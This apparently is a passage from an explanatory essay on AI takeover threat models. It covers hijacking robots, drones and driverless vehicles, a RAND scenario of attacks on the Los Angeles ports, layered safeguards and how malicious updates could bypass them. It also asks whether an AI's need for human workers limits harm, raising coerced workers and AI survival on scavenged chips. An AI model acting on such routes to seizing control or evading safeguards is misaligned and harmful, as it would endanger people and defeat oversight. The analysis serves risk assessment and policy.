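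The number of workers an AI needs affects how it could get them. Tens of millions would have to cooperate or submit to some kind of government, while a few hundred could be volunteers or prisoners.

### Hijacking machines that people already own

An AI or a criminal that wants only to do damage, not to run a civilisation, can use machines that other people have bought. Robots, drones and driverless cars are *cyber-physical systems*, meaning physical equipment run by software, so whoever controls the software controls the machine. The RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an attacker. The warning is about future robots with capable AI, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely this is.

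Such machines have had serious security weaknesses. In 2015 two researchers used a Jeep's mobile internet connection to take control of it on a motorway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025 researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in robots made by Unitree, one of the largest manufacturers of humanoids, that let a hijacked robot infect others nearby.

What an attacker could do depends on the kind of machine. The figures for 2025 are Denain and Rivière's estimates.

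| Machine | Made in 2025 | Production doubles every | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months | Shows, research, collecting data |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection and security |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Filming, farming and war |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |

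A hijacked vacuum cleaner can spy on a household but can hardly hurt anyone, and a factory arm can reach only the people beside it. Drones and vehicles are more dangerous because they can travel farther. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and they can cause trouble even when nobody has hijacked them. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

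Vermeer and colleagues imagine a much worse case at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the motorways and keep emergency services out. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of America's container traffic. Repair workers might also be scarce if robots had taken over their jobs.

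An attacker who hijacked a million small drones would still need explosives for them to carry, because a small drone does little damage by crashing. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to hit bombers at air bases far from the front. The drones were cheap, but Ukraine's president said the operation had taken more than 18 months to prepare. Hijacked cars would not need explosives, since they are heavy enough to kill by crashing.

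The safeguards that Vermeer and colleagues propose come in three layers. Manufacturers first design machines to be safe, for example by limiting a household robot's speed and strength and giving it a safe place to stop when something fails. Security comes next, including protection against tampering and hacking. Law is the top layer, and it could set standards, make manufacturers liable and ban the riskiest combinations, such as civilian robots with weapons. Some of the detailed proposals are:

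- Robots accept software updates only while they are plugged into an authorised charging station.
- An authorised person can always take control over an encrypted connection, and other wireless connections are mostly banned.
- Transmitters around sites such as refineries warn robots to keep away.
- Robots carry only the sensors, strength and computing power that their job needs.

The last of these would do the most against a capable AI, because a robot without hands, or without a computer able to run a large model, is less useful to whoever hijacks it. Wired updates would stop a passing hacker, but not someone who had broken into the manufacturer's systems and could send a malicious update to every charging station. Attackers could also target the connection that lets people control the robot. Vermeer and colleagues admit that almost all the broad restrictions have an economic cost, and that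 bans are hard to enforce. Chinese companies shipped more than 97 per cent of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, by Smart Analytics Global's count, so American rules would have to work mainly through imports.

An attacker does not need to hijack a machine that its owner has already put under an AI's control. If armies give AI control of their drones, a faulty system would have weapons as well as vehicles from the start.

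### What an AI's need for people prevents

An AI that needs people to run its power stations and make its chips has a reason not to kill everyone, but that reason covers only the people it needs. If keeping AI going took 50 million people, in line with Cotra's guess, that would be 0.6 per cent of the world's population. Those 50 million would need farmers, doctors and a working society around them, so the AI would have a reason to spare more people than that.

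An AI would also need fewer resources to survive than to expand. Suppose it had its own solar panels and a few robots to swap parts, and that a tenth of the world's chips failed each year. If the world started with the equivalent of 15 million H100s, the equivalent of about 1,000 would still work after 90 years. An AI that relied on scavenged parts could not grow, and even a small group of human survivors might be able to switch it off. This would not suit an AI seeking power, but a system trying only to finish some task might accept it.

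AI's need for people does even less to prevent other kinds of harm. An AI could steal money, shut down a port or kill thousands of people and still have all the engineers it needed. It could also take control and make people go on working, giving them instructions through earpieces if necessary. Lee hopes that people would not put up with that, but he expects it to become technically possible well before robots could replace them.

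An AI that planned badly could also kill the people it needed. The chip industry relies on knowledge that is mostly unwritten, so an AI that learned about the industry from documents might wrongly conclude that it could manage without people.

Cotra wants researchers to map everything needed to keep AI running, from mines and power plants to chip factories, and to record what people and machines each do. They could then estimate every year how many people could die without affecting the AI. She would treat a fall in the number of people needed from a million to a few thousand as a warning in itself, because a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors would then be enough to keep the AI running.
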